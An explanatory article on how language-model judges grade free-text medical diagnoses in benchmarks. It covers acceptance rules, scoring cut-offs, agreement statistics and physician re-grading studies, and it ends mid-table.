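# How reliable are language-model judges that grade medical answers?

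## What does it mean for a language model to grade a medical answer?

A medical benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or patient cases with known answers. Its main result is usually accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right. If a benchmark is multiple choice, a program can check the letter that the model chose. Many newer benchmarks ask the model to name the diagnosis in its own words, so someone has to decide whether "kidney stone" is right when the listed answer is "nephrolithiasis". Often a second language model, the judge, makes that decision by comparing the model's answer (the candidate answer) with the diagnosis that the benchmark treats as correct (the reference diagnosis). The published accuracy is then the share of candidate answers that the judge accepts.

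Researchers use language-model judges mainly to save physicians' time. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a Mayo Clinic review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, cites a study in which a judge graded each AI-written summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The practice is recent and growing fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues, found 134 healthcare studies that used a judge, 7 of them from 2024 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the studies, and GPT-4o was the most common single choice. Some 2026 papers use newer models. *DDX-TRACE* uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the models being tested, to reduce the risk that a judge favours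 its own answers.

### One verdict from start to finish

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,387 cases in which a language model plays the doctor, questions a simulated patient and commits to a one-line diagnosis. It reports results for fifteen models. Running each model once on every case produces more than 20,000 diagnoses, and a physician who spent a minute on each would need almost 350 hours to grade them.

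One case is a four-year-old boy with two months of abdominal pain and fever, a rash, a cough and wheezing. His liver and spleen are enlarged, his white-cell count is very high, and 80% of those cells are eosinophils, a type that is normally scarce. Immature cells make up 45% of his bone marrow. The model being tested answered "acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) with eosinophilia", but the reference diagnosis is "acute myeloid leukemia with eosinophilia".

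A program inserts the case, the candidate answer and the reference diagnosis into a grading prompt, which contains the judge's instructions, and sends it to GPT-4o, which acts as the judge. The judge must accept synonyms and standard abbreviations, such as "MI" for "myocardial infarction". It must also accept small differences in specificity when the core diagnosis is the same, such as "pneumonia" for "community-acquired pneumonia". It must reject a different condition, a symptom given in place of a diagnosis, a category too broad to identify the disease, such as "infection" for "bacterial meningitis", and an undecided answer, such as "appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis". The judge must reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

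Lymphoblastic and myeloid leukemia are different diseases, so the boy's case counts as an error. The program scores every other case the same way, from a one-word verdict, and averages the scores. GPT-4o, playing the doctor, averaged 31.55% after conversations with the patient and 67.47% when it received the standardized record all at once.

The boy's case also shows that a judge grading against a reference answer cannot correct a mistake in the reference. The immature cells in his marrow lacked myeloperoxidase, an enzyme typical of the myeloid line, and carried CD19, CD10, CD22 and CD20, which are markers of the B-lymphocyte line. Given those findings, the model's answer looks better than the reference, and Mohamed and colleagues themselves describe it as a plausible label that fits the B-cell markers. But the judge's task is to compare the answer with the reference, so "incorrect" is the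 right verdict even if the reference is mistaken.

### Why not use answer options or text matching?

Answer options make grading trivial, but they also make the task easier, because a model can recognise a diagnosis that it would not have produced unprompted. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 cases with and without options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them. Accuracy fell for every model and on every dataset, and for one small model, Qwen3-4B, it fell from 79.0% to 25.0% on a set of dermatology cases. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions differed slightly between the two versions and the 57.0% depends on a judge's grading. If that judge was lenient, the true drop is larger.

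Text matching keeps the free-text answer and compares its wording with that of the correct answer. It fails on the kidney stone example because "kidney stone" and "nephrolithiasis" name the same condition but share no words. Looser matching, which rewards overlap, can wrongly match different diseases. The two leukemia diagnoses above are different diseases, yet they share four of their five words, not counting the abbreviation.

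Fang and colleagues graded GPT-5-mini's free-text answers by text matching, first alone and then with a judge added. Their program scored the text similarity between each answer and the original answer options, and accepted a match only if the similarity was at least 80 out of 100 and at least 5 points higher than for the next closest option. Text matching alone gave a score of 50.0%. When a judge graded the answers left unmatched or ambiguous, the score rose to 75.9%. Some of the judge's additional acceptances may be wrong, so correct answers missed by text matching may not explain the whole difference.

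Questions about medical images provide more direct evidence. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge and a string matcher agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 answers to closed questions. An annotator examined 150 of the disagreements and agreed with the judge on 91.3% of them. The matcher had mishandled synonyms, option letters and formatting. On 200 free-form answers, which are a harder test, the annotator and the judge agreed on 96.5%. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and not a clinician, which matters more for deciding whether two answers name the same disease than for spotting a formatting error.

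### Formats of judgment

The MedRoundsQA prompt is an example of a **binary match**, in which the judge compares one candidate answer with one reference and gives one of two verdicts. Judges that use this format can receive different information. The prompt in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation in Brazilian Portuguese, contains only the two diagnoses and counts an answer as correct when it is "identical or clinically equivalent". Without the case, the judge cannot check whether a vaguer answer would still identify the right disease in that patient. Fang and colleagues withhold the reference instead. Their judge receives the candidate answer and the original list of options, then picks the option that names the same disease or replies "NONE". A program compares the pick with the answer key. Because the judge isn't told which option is the reference, it cannot accept an answer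 just for resembling it.

On a **graded scale with a cut-off**, the judge gives a score and the benchmark's designers decide which scores count as correct. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft AI project, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The judge, OpenAI's o3, is given the full case file and scores each diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians. A 5 means the diagnosis is clinically identical to the reference or strictly more specific. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, and treatment would be largely unchanged. A 3 means the general category is right but there is a major error, for example in the cause or the site. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

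*MedEvoEval* (2026) also has five levels, but only the top one, an exact or clinically equivalent diagnosis, counts towards its strict accuracy. A "mostly correct" diagnosis with a minor deviation therefore fails in *MedEvoEval* but passes in the other benchmark. *MedEvoEval* also lowers the diagnosis grade when the treatment plan has a major deviation, so its diagnostic accuracy partly measures treatment.

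Longer answers, such as a piece of advice or a whole consultation, have no single phrase to match, so designers write **rubric criteria**, each a yes-or-no requirement. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the judge reads the conversation and one criterion, then replies "Yes" or "No".

In the last common format, the **comparison of two answers**, the judge names the better one or calls them equal. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so *ConRub-Med* (2026) runs each comparison twice with the order swapped and keeps a preference only if the same answer wins both times. These comparisons produce a ranking of models but no accuracy figure, because the better of two answers may still be wrong.

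### A broad rule is not a lenient judge

Every accuracy figure depends on an acceptance rule, the standard for which candidate answers count as correct. Some rules are deliberately broad. Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". Both terms refer to an infection of the heart's lining, but only the second names the bacterium. The researchers reason that two physicians could use these different terms and still treat the patient identically, and they designed their scale around that idea. An infectious-disease specialist might object to this rule because the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium, but a judge that accepts the shorter answer under a same-treatment rule has applied the rule correctly.

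*DynamicDx* (2026) specifies for each case how broad an accurate answer can be. Its judge receives one list of answers to count as accurate, which can include a broader disease or syndrome, and another list of answers that earn partial credit.

A judge makes a **false acceptance** when it marks as correct an answer that physicians applying the same rule would mark wrong, and a **false rejection** when it marks as wrong an answer that they would mark correct. A lenient judge tends to make more false acceptances than false rejections. Under the prompt in *ROUNDS*, for example, a complication of a disease does not count as the same disease, so a judge that accepts one makes a false acceptance, even if the answer might be acceptable under another benchmark's rule.

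A broad rule and a lenient judge are easy to confuse because both raise the published accuracy. A reader who knows that the rule is broad can interpret the score accordingly, but knowing the rule doesn't show where the judge departed from it. To find those departures, physicians have to re-grade the same answers under the same rule. If the physicians require the name of the bacterium while the judge's instructions allow its omission, their disagreements with the judge reflect the difference between the two rules and reveal little about the judge.

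### Counting the judge's errors

Suppose that physicians and a judge grade the same 100 candidate answers under the same rule, with these invented results:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 60 | 10 (false acceptances) | 70 |
| **Judge rejects** | 0 (false rejections) | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge's **sensitivity** is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here 60 of 60, or 100%. Its **specificity** is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The **confirmation rate** is the share of accepted answers that physicians confirm are correct, here 60 of 70, or 86%. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and the confirmation rate "precision". Overall agreement is 90%, because the judge and the physicians give the same verdict on 90 of the 100 answers (60 correct and 30 wrong).

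Some of that agreement would occur by luck. **Cohen's kappa** subtracts it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge accepts 70% of the answers and the physicians accept 60%. If both gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both accept 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the answers and both reject 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

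Both 90% and 0.78 look respectable. Yet the benchmark would publish an accuracy of 70% where physicians find 60%, since all ten errors run in the same direction. Agreement depends on the sum of false acceptances and false rejections, whereas the error in the published accuracy depends on their difference. Three judges who grade the same 100 answers can therefore agree with physicians equally often and publish very different scores:

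| Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Agreement | Kappa | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.78 | 70% |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Strict | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |

Kappa hardly differs between the three judges in the table. This matters because many validations report agreement and kappa. When Mohamed and colleagues checked GPT-4o against the majority vote of three resident physicians on 200 dialogues, agreement was roughly 88 to 90% and kappa about 0.70 to 0.80. Any of the three judges in the table would fit those figures. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge and trained annotators agreed on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items, or 95.37%, but that percentage alone doesn't show the direction of the other 179 disagreements.

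Medical regulators have faced this problem with diagnostic tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages using overall agreement or kappa alone, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement on positive or negative cases is very low. In its example, a new test matches the reference standard for 212 of 220 people (96%), but seven of the eight errors are missed cases, so the test detects only 86% of people who have the condition (its sensitivity).

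*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out another advantage of sensitivity and specificity, which is that they do not depend on how many of the answers are correct. If the lenient judge grades a harder benchmark, where only 20 of 100 answers are right, it accepts all 20 and, with the same specificity of 75%, also accepts 20 of the 80 wrong ones. Agreement falls to 80% and the confirmation rate to 50%, though the judge has not changed. Keeping specificity at 75% assumes that the wrong answers on both benchmarks are of a similar kind. The FDA warns that a test looks better than it is when a study leaves out the difficult cases, and the same should hold for judges, because a diagnosis in the wrong organ is easier to reject than one that is nearly right.

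Real judges err mostly in one direction, though not always the same one. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with a human consensus on whether 50 responses were appropriate. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 and too strict on 1. The counts were 16 and 3 for Claude Opus, 12 and 3 for Gemini, and 10 and 4 for Grok. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the paper's author was one of the human raters and two independent clinicians agreed with each other only moderately.

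Judges can also be too strict. When physicians re-graded 112 diagnoses from the Microsoft benchmark, they disagreed with the judge on five and found it too strict in four of them. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns on general trivia questions. Judges tended to be lenient towards under-specified answers, but those that agreed best with humans wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. Some judges make few errors of either kind. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked several GPT-5.1 judges, and each had a confirmation rate of at least 95% and a sensitivity of at least 96%. Their tasks were narrower than deciding whether two diagnoses match, such as extracting the final diagnosis from a response or finding its position in a list.

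## How does the rule for accepting a diagnosis change the score?

An acceptance rule must specify how close in meaning an answer must be to the reference diagnosis and how firmly the model must commit to that answer. The second requirement is needed because a model can give a single diagnosis, rank ten, or name the right disease but dismiss it. Benchmarks differ on both requirements, and the choice of rule can change a score by more than 20 percentage points.

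The strictest standard accepts only the exact name of the reference diagnosis. A slightly broader standard also accepts synonyms on a fixed list. Clinical equivalence goes further and accepts any wording a physician would take to mean the same disease. Under a same-management standard, the answer may omit or slightly misstate a detail as long as the patient would receive largely the same care. The broadest standard requires only the correct general category of disease.

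Benchmarks also differ in how firmly a model must commit to a diagnosis. Strict ones count only the model's single or first diagnosis. Others give credit if the reference diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis). A few count any mention of it, even in the model's reasoning.

The table below shows how five invented answers are graded under each rule when the reference diagnosis is "acute calculous cholecystitis", inflammation of the gallbladder caused by gallstones. The first five rules apply only to the model's first diagnosis. The last two accept the reference diagnosis, or a listed synonym, anywhere in the list or the response.

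| Candidate answer | Exact name | Listed synonym | Clinically equivalent | Same management | General category | In the list | Mentioned anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acute gallstone cholecystitis" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Acute cholecystitis" | no | no | unclear | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Gallbladder disease" | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| "1. Pneumonia, 2. Acute calculous cholecystitis, 3. Heart attack" | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
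| "Pneumonia. Acute calculous cholecystitis is ruled out." | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| **Accuracy** | 0% | 20% | 20% or 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The same five answers score from 0% to 60%, depending on the rule. The general-category rule and the mention rule both give 60%, but only one answer passes both. A benchmark that accepted any answer that passed either rule would accept all five.

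The "unclear" entry is hard to grade because physicians could disagree about it. Gallstones cause most cases of acute cholecystitis, and surgeons usually remove the gallbladder, so many physicians would treat "acute cholecystitis" as the same diagnosis. Others would object that the inflammation can occur without stones, mostly in patients who are already critically ill. If the prompt requires only clinical equivalence, the judge has to decide whether the two diagnoses match.

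### What the grading prompts specify

Published grading instructions differ in how many of these decisions they specify. The table compares the MedRoundsQA prompt (September 2026), the prompt from the Brazilian Portuguese evaluation (June 2026) and the scoring scale of the Microsoft benchmark (2025).

| Type of answer | Mohamed and colleagues | *Beyond English benchmarks* | Nori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
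| Less specific than the reference | Correct if the core diagnosis is the same; incorrect if it is a broader category | Not addressed | Correct if management is largely unchanged |
| More specific than the reference | Correct if the core diagnosis is the same | Not addressed | Correct if the added detail is directly related |
| Undecided between diagnoses | Incorrect | Not addressed | Not addressed |
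| Several diagnoses | Correct only if the reference is clearly the primary or final one | Not addressed | Incorrect if an unrelated diagnosis accompanies the right one |
| Reference named but ruled out | Incorrect | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The MedRoundsQA prompt covers the most situations. It even excludes a disease that the answer mentions only as past history, such as "history of asthma". But two of its instructions conflict when an answer is slightly too general. The judge must accept "stroke" for "ischemic stroke" if nothing implies a hemorrhage, because the core diagnosis is the same. It must also reject a broader category that "does not uniquely imply" the reference. "Acute cholecystitis" fits both descriptions when the reference is more specific, so the prompt supports both accepting and rejecting it.

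The Brazilian prompt accepts equivalent diagnoses and defines an incorrect answer as "wrong or unrelated to the correct one". An answer such as "gallbladder disease" fits neither category because it is related to the reference but not equivalent to it. The prompt also has no rule for answers that hedge by giving several diagnoses, as the tested models sometimes do. For example, o3-mini answered "Post-infectious immune-mediated demyelination (ADEM/acute transverse myelitis spectrum)", which covers at least two conditions. The judge rejected it because the reference was "Neuro-Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne viral infection affecting the nervous system. If the reference had been one of the conditions o3-mini listed, the judge would have had no instruction to follow.

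For the same case, the judge accepted an answer in Portuguese from DeepSeek-R1 that translates as "neurological complications of Chikungunya infection (myelitis and encephalitis)". The reference does not specify inflammation of the spinal cord and brain. Accepting the answer seems fair under an equivalence rule, but the judge did not have the case, so it could not check the added detail.

These differences could reverse the verdict on the same pair of diagnoses. For example, "bacterial endocarditis" can pass on Microsoft's scale without naming the bacterium. It could reasonably fail under the MedRoundsQA prompt, because many bacteria cause endocarditis and the answer does not imply a particular one.

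### The same-management rule in Microsoft's benchmark

Nori and colleagues give the most detailed account of a same-management rule. Before scoring a candidate answer, their judge compares it with the reference on the core disease, its cause and its site in the body, and on the answer's specificity and completeness. The two lowest scores are for answers that miss the general category or match it only loosely. An answer that scores 2 shares only superficial features with the reference, such as a manifestation without its cause. An answer that scores 1 has no meaningful overlap with the reference, and acting on it would probably harm the patient.

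The rule accepts a diagnosis that scores 4 but not one that scores 3, because the errors that earn a 3 would change the tests or the prognosis, while those that earn a 4 leave management largely unchanged. The judge especially needs the case file under this rule, since whether a missing detail changes treatment depends on the patient. The judge can also use the file to check whether the findings support a more specific answer.

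Choosing between a 4 and a 3 still requires clinical judgement. Omitting the bacterium from a diagnosis of endocarditis could count as a missing secondary detail, which earns a 4, or as a major error about the cause, which earns a 3.

To validate the judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded two sets of diagnoses for the same 56 test cases. One set came from the company's most accurate diagnostic system, a version of MAI-DxO, which makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. The other contained one randomly chosen diagnosis per case from practising physicians who had attempted it. After the researchers converted all scores to correct or incorrect, agreement between the judge and the in-house physicians (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

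That difference in kappa comes from only five disagreements between the judge and the in-house physicians across 112 diagnoses. They agreed on at least 91% of each set. Three disagreements about the AI system's diagnoses and two about the humans' would be enough to produce both kappas.

The judge was too strict in four of the five disagreements, so it accepted three fewer diagnoses than the in-house physicians did and understated accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points over the two sets combined. This somewhat eases the worry that the judge would favor its own model's answers, which was reasonable because OpenAI's o3 was both the judge and the model underlying MAI-DxO.

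The check produced only five disagreements, which is too few to estimate the error rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 10%. The in-house physicians graded one AI system and a sample of human answers, but the benchmark also ranks weaker models, which may make different kinds of mistakes. The physicians also tested whether the judge applied the scale correctly. It would take a separate test to show that patients whose diagnoses score 4 would receive the same care.

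### Moving the cut-off

Changing the cut-off would change the accuracy calculated from the same scores. With a cut-off of 5, every answer that lacks a secondary detail would fail. With a cut-off of 3, an answer could pass even if it contained an error that changes the tests the patient needs, or if it added an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. Nori and colleagues plot the scores of individual test cases but do not report accuracy at other cut-offs, so the size of the effect on their headline figures is unknown.

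The cut-off can also change which model comes first. Suppose model A scores 5 on 60 of 100 cases and 4 on another 10, while model B scores 5 on 45 cases and 4 on another 30. A leads 60% to 45% at a cut-off of 5, but B leads 75% to 70% at a cut-off of 4.

The same cut-off can also represent different rules. *Lung-R1* (2026), which tests a model for lung disease, reports the share of answers that score at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Its reference answers can contain several diagnoses, and a 4 means the main ones are "basically correct, with secondary omissions or wording differences". The definition includes nothing about management, so an answer could earn a 4 while omitting a secondary diagnosis that needs its own treatment.

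Some benchmarks average the judge's scores instead of setting a cut-off. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge gives 10 points for an exact match, 5 for a "clinically relevant" alternative and 0 for a miss. The paper converts the mean over 302 cases into a percentage and calls it the Diagnostic Accuracy Score. A score of 60% could mean 60% exact matches and 40% misses, or 20% exact matches and 80% alternatives. Models with these two sets of results would be very different in use, so readers need the number of exact matches as well as the average.

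Scales also differ in what earns partial credit. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), an answer earns 50 points out of 100 when it includes the correct diagnosis but does not put it first. *DDX-TRACE* separates two kinds of partial success that other scales merge. A nearly correct diagnosis that lacks a qualifier scores 2 out of 3, and a wrong diagnosis that appears among the reference's plausible alternatives scores 1.

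### Grading by disease code

Some researchers use an existing classification of diseases to decide whether an answer is close enough. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) uses Orphanet, a catalogue that gives each rare disease a code and arranges the codes in a hierarchy. An answer counts as correct if its code is that of the reference diagnosis or of the parent term directly above the reference. For example, "cryoglobulinemic vasculitis" is accepted for "mixed cryoglobulinemia type II". The model also lists its 20 most probable diseases for each case, so the evaluation can accept a correct answer that isn't ranked first.

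*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) compares diagnoses using ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Even its "exact" match accepts an answer coded E78.1 (one specific disorder of blood fats) when the reference is coded E78 (the whole group). Its "approximate" match also accepts a listed alternative diagnosis, a code that shares the reference's top levels, or a phrase that is close in meaning.

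The Orphanet rule accepts an answer broader than the reference, while the ICD-10 rule accepts a narrower one. For lists of possible diagnoses, *Beyond English benchmarks* accepts both. It gives credit for terms up to two levels above or below the reference in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary.

Codes make the rule explicit, and a program will apply it the same way every time. But a step in a code hierarchy has no fixed clinical meaning. One parent term may cover two diseases with the same treatment, and another may cover dozens with different treatments. Software also has to convert the model's free text into a code before comparing answers, and it can pick the wrong code. Some very rare diseases have no ICD-10 code of their own. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, found that cases where the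 true or predicted disease lacked a code made up a substantial share of every model's wrong answers.

### First choice, list or mention

Studies that grade the same outputs under a strict and a broad rule give the clearest evidence of how requiring a model to commit to one diagnosis changes its score. An early example is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model included the correct diagnosis somewhere in its list in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Two physicians graded the lists, so errors by a language-model judge cannot explain the gap.

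In one of their cases, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model listed cutaneous anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and put erysipeloid, the skin disease that this bacterium causes, third. The answer received 5 out of 5 because the scale gives full marks to any list that contains the exact diagnosis. It would be marked wrong under a rule that accepts only the first diagnosis.

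More recent studies show gaps of similar size:

| Model and cases | First or final diagnosis | Broader rule | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, *New England Journal* cases | 52% | 78.3% (in the list) | 26 |
| GPT-5, rare diseases at the first visit | 57.1% | 72.3% (top five) | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, case reports with full information | 69% | 86% (top five) | 17 |
| RareScale with GPT-4o, infectious diseases | 27.8% | 71.1% (in the list) | 43 |
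| 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, rare diseases | 15.5% | 25.3% (mentioned anywhere) | 10 |

The GPT-5 figures come from *RareLens* (2026), which covers 8,567 cases, and the Gemini figures come from Chiu and colleagues. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes RareScale, a system for suggesting rare diseases. The last row comes from Singh and colleagues. The cases and list lengths differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In these rows, a reader who confuses the two kinds of accuracy can be wrong by 10 to 43 points.

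The 78.3% for o1-preview is easy to confuse with the 78.6% that Nori and colleagues report for o3, because the scores are almost the same and the cases come from the same journal series. But o1-preview received the case information all at once and earned credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in its list. In Nori and colleagues' Microsoft benchmark, o3 had to request each finding and then commit to one diagnosis. The Microsoft rule was more forgiving about missing details, so neither test was stricter in every respect.

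Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for the "mentioned anywhere" rule. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on reasoning written by an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been shown the correct diagnoses. In the main version, a filter first removed phrases that revealed the answer, such as "ground truth is X". They tested the models on 2,000 cases covering 250 rare diseases. A program, not a language-model judge, checked whether the correct disease appeared anywhere in the response and whether it appeared in the final diagnosis, which the model had to put between special markers.

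The teacher mentioned the correct disease in 25.3% of cases but gave it as the final diagnosis in only 15.5%. Poor formatting explains little of this gap. When the program also searched the closing text of responses without markers, the teacher's accuracy rose to only 16.3%. In most of the remaining cases, the teacher mentioned the correct disease as a possibility but gave a different final diagnosis.

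A mention is therefore better evidence that a model can think of a disease than that it can diagnose it, so Singh and colleagues never count mentions as accuracy. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) do the same in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*. They report a separate "hint score" for cases where the correct disease appears during the reasoning, whether or not it becomes the final answer.

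### When the rule changes the comparison between models

A broad rule often raises some models' scores more than others, which can change how the models compare. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the filtered student and the teacher score about the same when any mention of the correct diagnosis counts, at 25.5% and 25.3%. When only the final diagnosis counts, the student leads by 19.6% to 15.5%, a statistically significant difference.

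The researchers also varied how strictly the program matched the names in the final diagnosis. The student stayed ahead at all 22 settings, but the size of its lead changed. It led by 2.2 points at the loosest settings, where even a very short run of shared characters could count as a match. The lead was 2.6 to 2.9 points at intermediate settings and 4.0 points at the default, which requires an exact name or synonym.

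The loose settings must have added more to the teacher's score than to the student's, because an equal increase would have left the difference unchanged. Singh and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to loose matching inflating all scores equally, but this cannot be the whole explanation.

*RareLens* also shows a smaller gap between models when a correct diagnosis can appear anywhere in the top five. Once follow-up information was available, its own model led GPT-5 by 7.4 points on the first diagnosis (88.4% against 81.0%) but by only 4.2 points on the top five (96.1% against 91.9%). Both models' top-five scores were above 90%, which left little room for a difference.

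The rule can also change which model ranks higher, although the margins in this example are small. In the interactive test by Chiu and colleagues, where models had to gather information before answering, Llama 4 Maverick beat Qwen 3 by 23% to 21% when only the first diagnosis counted, but Qwen 3 won by 31% to 27% when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted.

The rule can also change which diseases appear difficult. With RareScale, the correct diagnosis was somewhere in the list for 71.1% of infectious disease cases and 53.3% of congenital disorder cases, so congenital disorders seem harder by that rule. If the correct diagnosis must be first in the list, infectious diseases seem harder, with 27.8% correct compared with 43.3%. The congenital percentages are imprecise because there were only 30 cases.

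### The case for broad rules and the case against

The best argument for accepting more than the exact name is that physicians use different names for the same diagnosis. A rule that rejects "kidney stone" for "nephrolithiasis" measures vocabulary, and the large difference between text matching and a judge in *ROUNDS* suggests how much accepting synonyms can change the score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject exact matching of whole responses for this reason in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*. Hardly anyone defends requiring exact names in free-text answers, so the dispute is about how far beyond synonyms a rule should go.

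Supporters of a same-management rule argue that a diagnosis matters because of what the physician does next. If two names lead to the same treatment, marking one as wrong penalises a difference that the patient would never notice. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule for final diagnoses, requiring every clinically essential detail, including the organism, site, subtype and cause, because leaving one out can change the meaning of the diagnosis. They allow looser matches only for reasoning and image descriptions, where the same evidence can reasonably be described at different levels of detail.

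Both rules are defensible, and a detail that changes treatment is essential under both. The rules differ over details that affect something else, such as prognosis, genetic counselling or eligibility for a trial. A benchmark for emergency care can ignore some of these details, but one for rare genetic diseases probably has to take them into account.

Broader rules for accepting a diagnosis are also harder to apply. Checking for an exact name requires no medical knowledge, and checking for a synonym requires a good list. Deciding whether management would change requires the judge to know how both conditions are treated and to apply that knowledge to a particular patient. Broader rules may be closer to what physicians care about, but they may also give the judge more chances to make mistakes.

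The case for accepting a list of diagnoses depends on who will use it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, use top-five accuracy as their main measure because their model, RaDaR, is meant to give physicians a short list to consider. They chose five as a compromise between covering plausible alternatives and keeping the list quick to review. In their randomized trial, physicians with access to both RaDaR and the internet were 21.4 percentage points more accurate on rare diseases than physicians with the internet alone. But a physician still has to pick the right disease from the list, so a top-five score does not predict how often the physician will be right. For a patient who consults a chatbot alone and acts on its first suggestion, first-choice accuracy is more relevant.

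Lists can also make comparisons with physicians unfair. In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues let RaDaR name up to ten diseases at each visit of 113 patients whose rare disease had gone undiagnosed. In 61% of cases, the model listed the final diagnosis before the patient's physicians had documented any suspicion of it. But physicians may consider several diseases without writing them all down, and the other diseases on the model's list did not count against it. Chen and colleagues partly address this by also reporting results for the model's top one, three and five suggestions.

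A benchmark can penalise long lists directly. *EarlyDx* (2026), which tests the prediction of emergency-department diagnoses, has a judge match each predicted diagnosis to at most one reference diagnosis. Recall is the share of reference diagnoses that are matched, and precision is the share of predictions that are matched. If a patient has two diagnoses and the model lists ten, including both, recall is 100% but precision is 20%. The F1 score, which combines the two and is closer to the lower one, is 33%.

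This method suits patients who really have several diagnoses. It can be misleading when the reference is a list of possibilities, as in one part of *Beyond English benchmarks*. For a patient with Sweet syndrome, an inflammatory skin disease, the reference list contained 11 items. The o3-mini model named three diseases, all of them on that list, with Sweet syndrome second. Matching by name gives this answer a precision of 100%, a recall of 27% and an F1 score of 43%. The same answer would be correct under a rule that accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in the model's list, but wrong under a rule that counts only the first item.

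When the reference is a confirmed diagnosis, precision measures the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct, which list-based accuracy does not. On 24 case reports, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 39% of the reference diagnoses under their strict rule, but only 20% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. o4-mini recovered 45%, and 32% of its diagnoses were correct. The two models differed less in how many correct diagnoses they found than in how many wrong ones a physician would have to rule out.

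## What do physicians find when they re-grade diagnoses?

In two checks from 2026, physicians confirmed about 69% of the answers that a judge had accepted. In a third check, on 200 final diagnoses, a clinician confirmed every answer the judge had accepted. The judges were different models, but much of the difference in results probably comes from which answers the physicians re-graded.

### The residents' review in ROUNDS

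In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini judges the free-text diagnoses that text matching cannot resolve by pairing each one with an answer option. Its prompt begins "You are a strict medical evaluator". A synonym counts as a match, as does the same disease at another stage or severity. Complications and other diseases that a physician might consider for the same symptoms do not. If the judge cannot decide, it must answer "NONE", and the diagnosis is marked wrong. In theory, these instructions should lead to more false rejections than false acceptances.

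To check the judge, Fang and colleagues took five of its acceptances and five of its rejections for each of seven models. Two resident physicians independently graded the 70 answers, choosing the option that each answer matched, "None of the options" or "Not sure". They did not know which model had written the answer, which option was correct or what the judge had decided.

Without five "Not sure" replies, this gave 135 ratings. The residents chose the same option as the judge in 109 of them, or 80.7%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.72. They agreed with each other on 84.6% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.75. By these measures the judge was nearly as close to a resident as the residents were to each other. But the disagreements that matter for the score almost all ran in one direction:

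| Judge's verdict | Ratings | Resident disagreed about the match |
|---|---|---|
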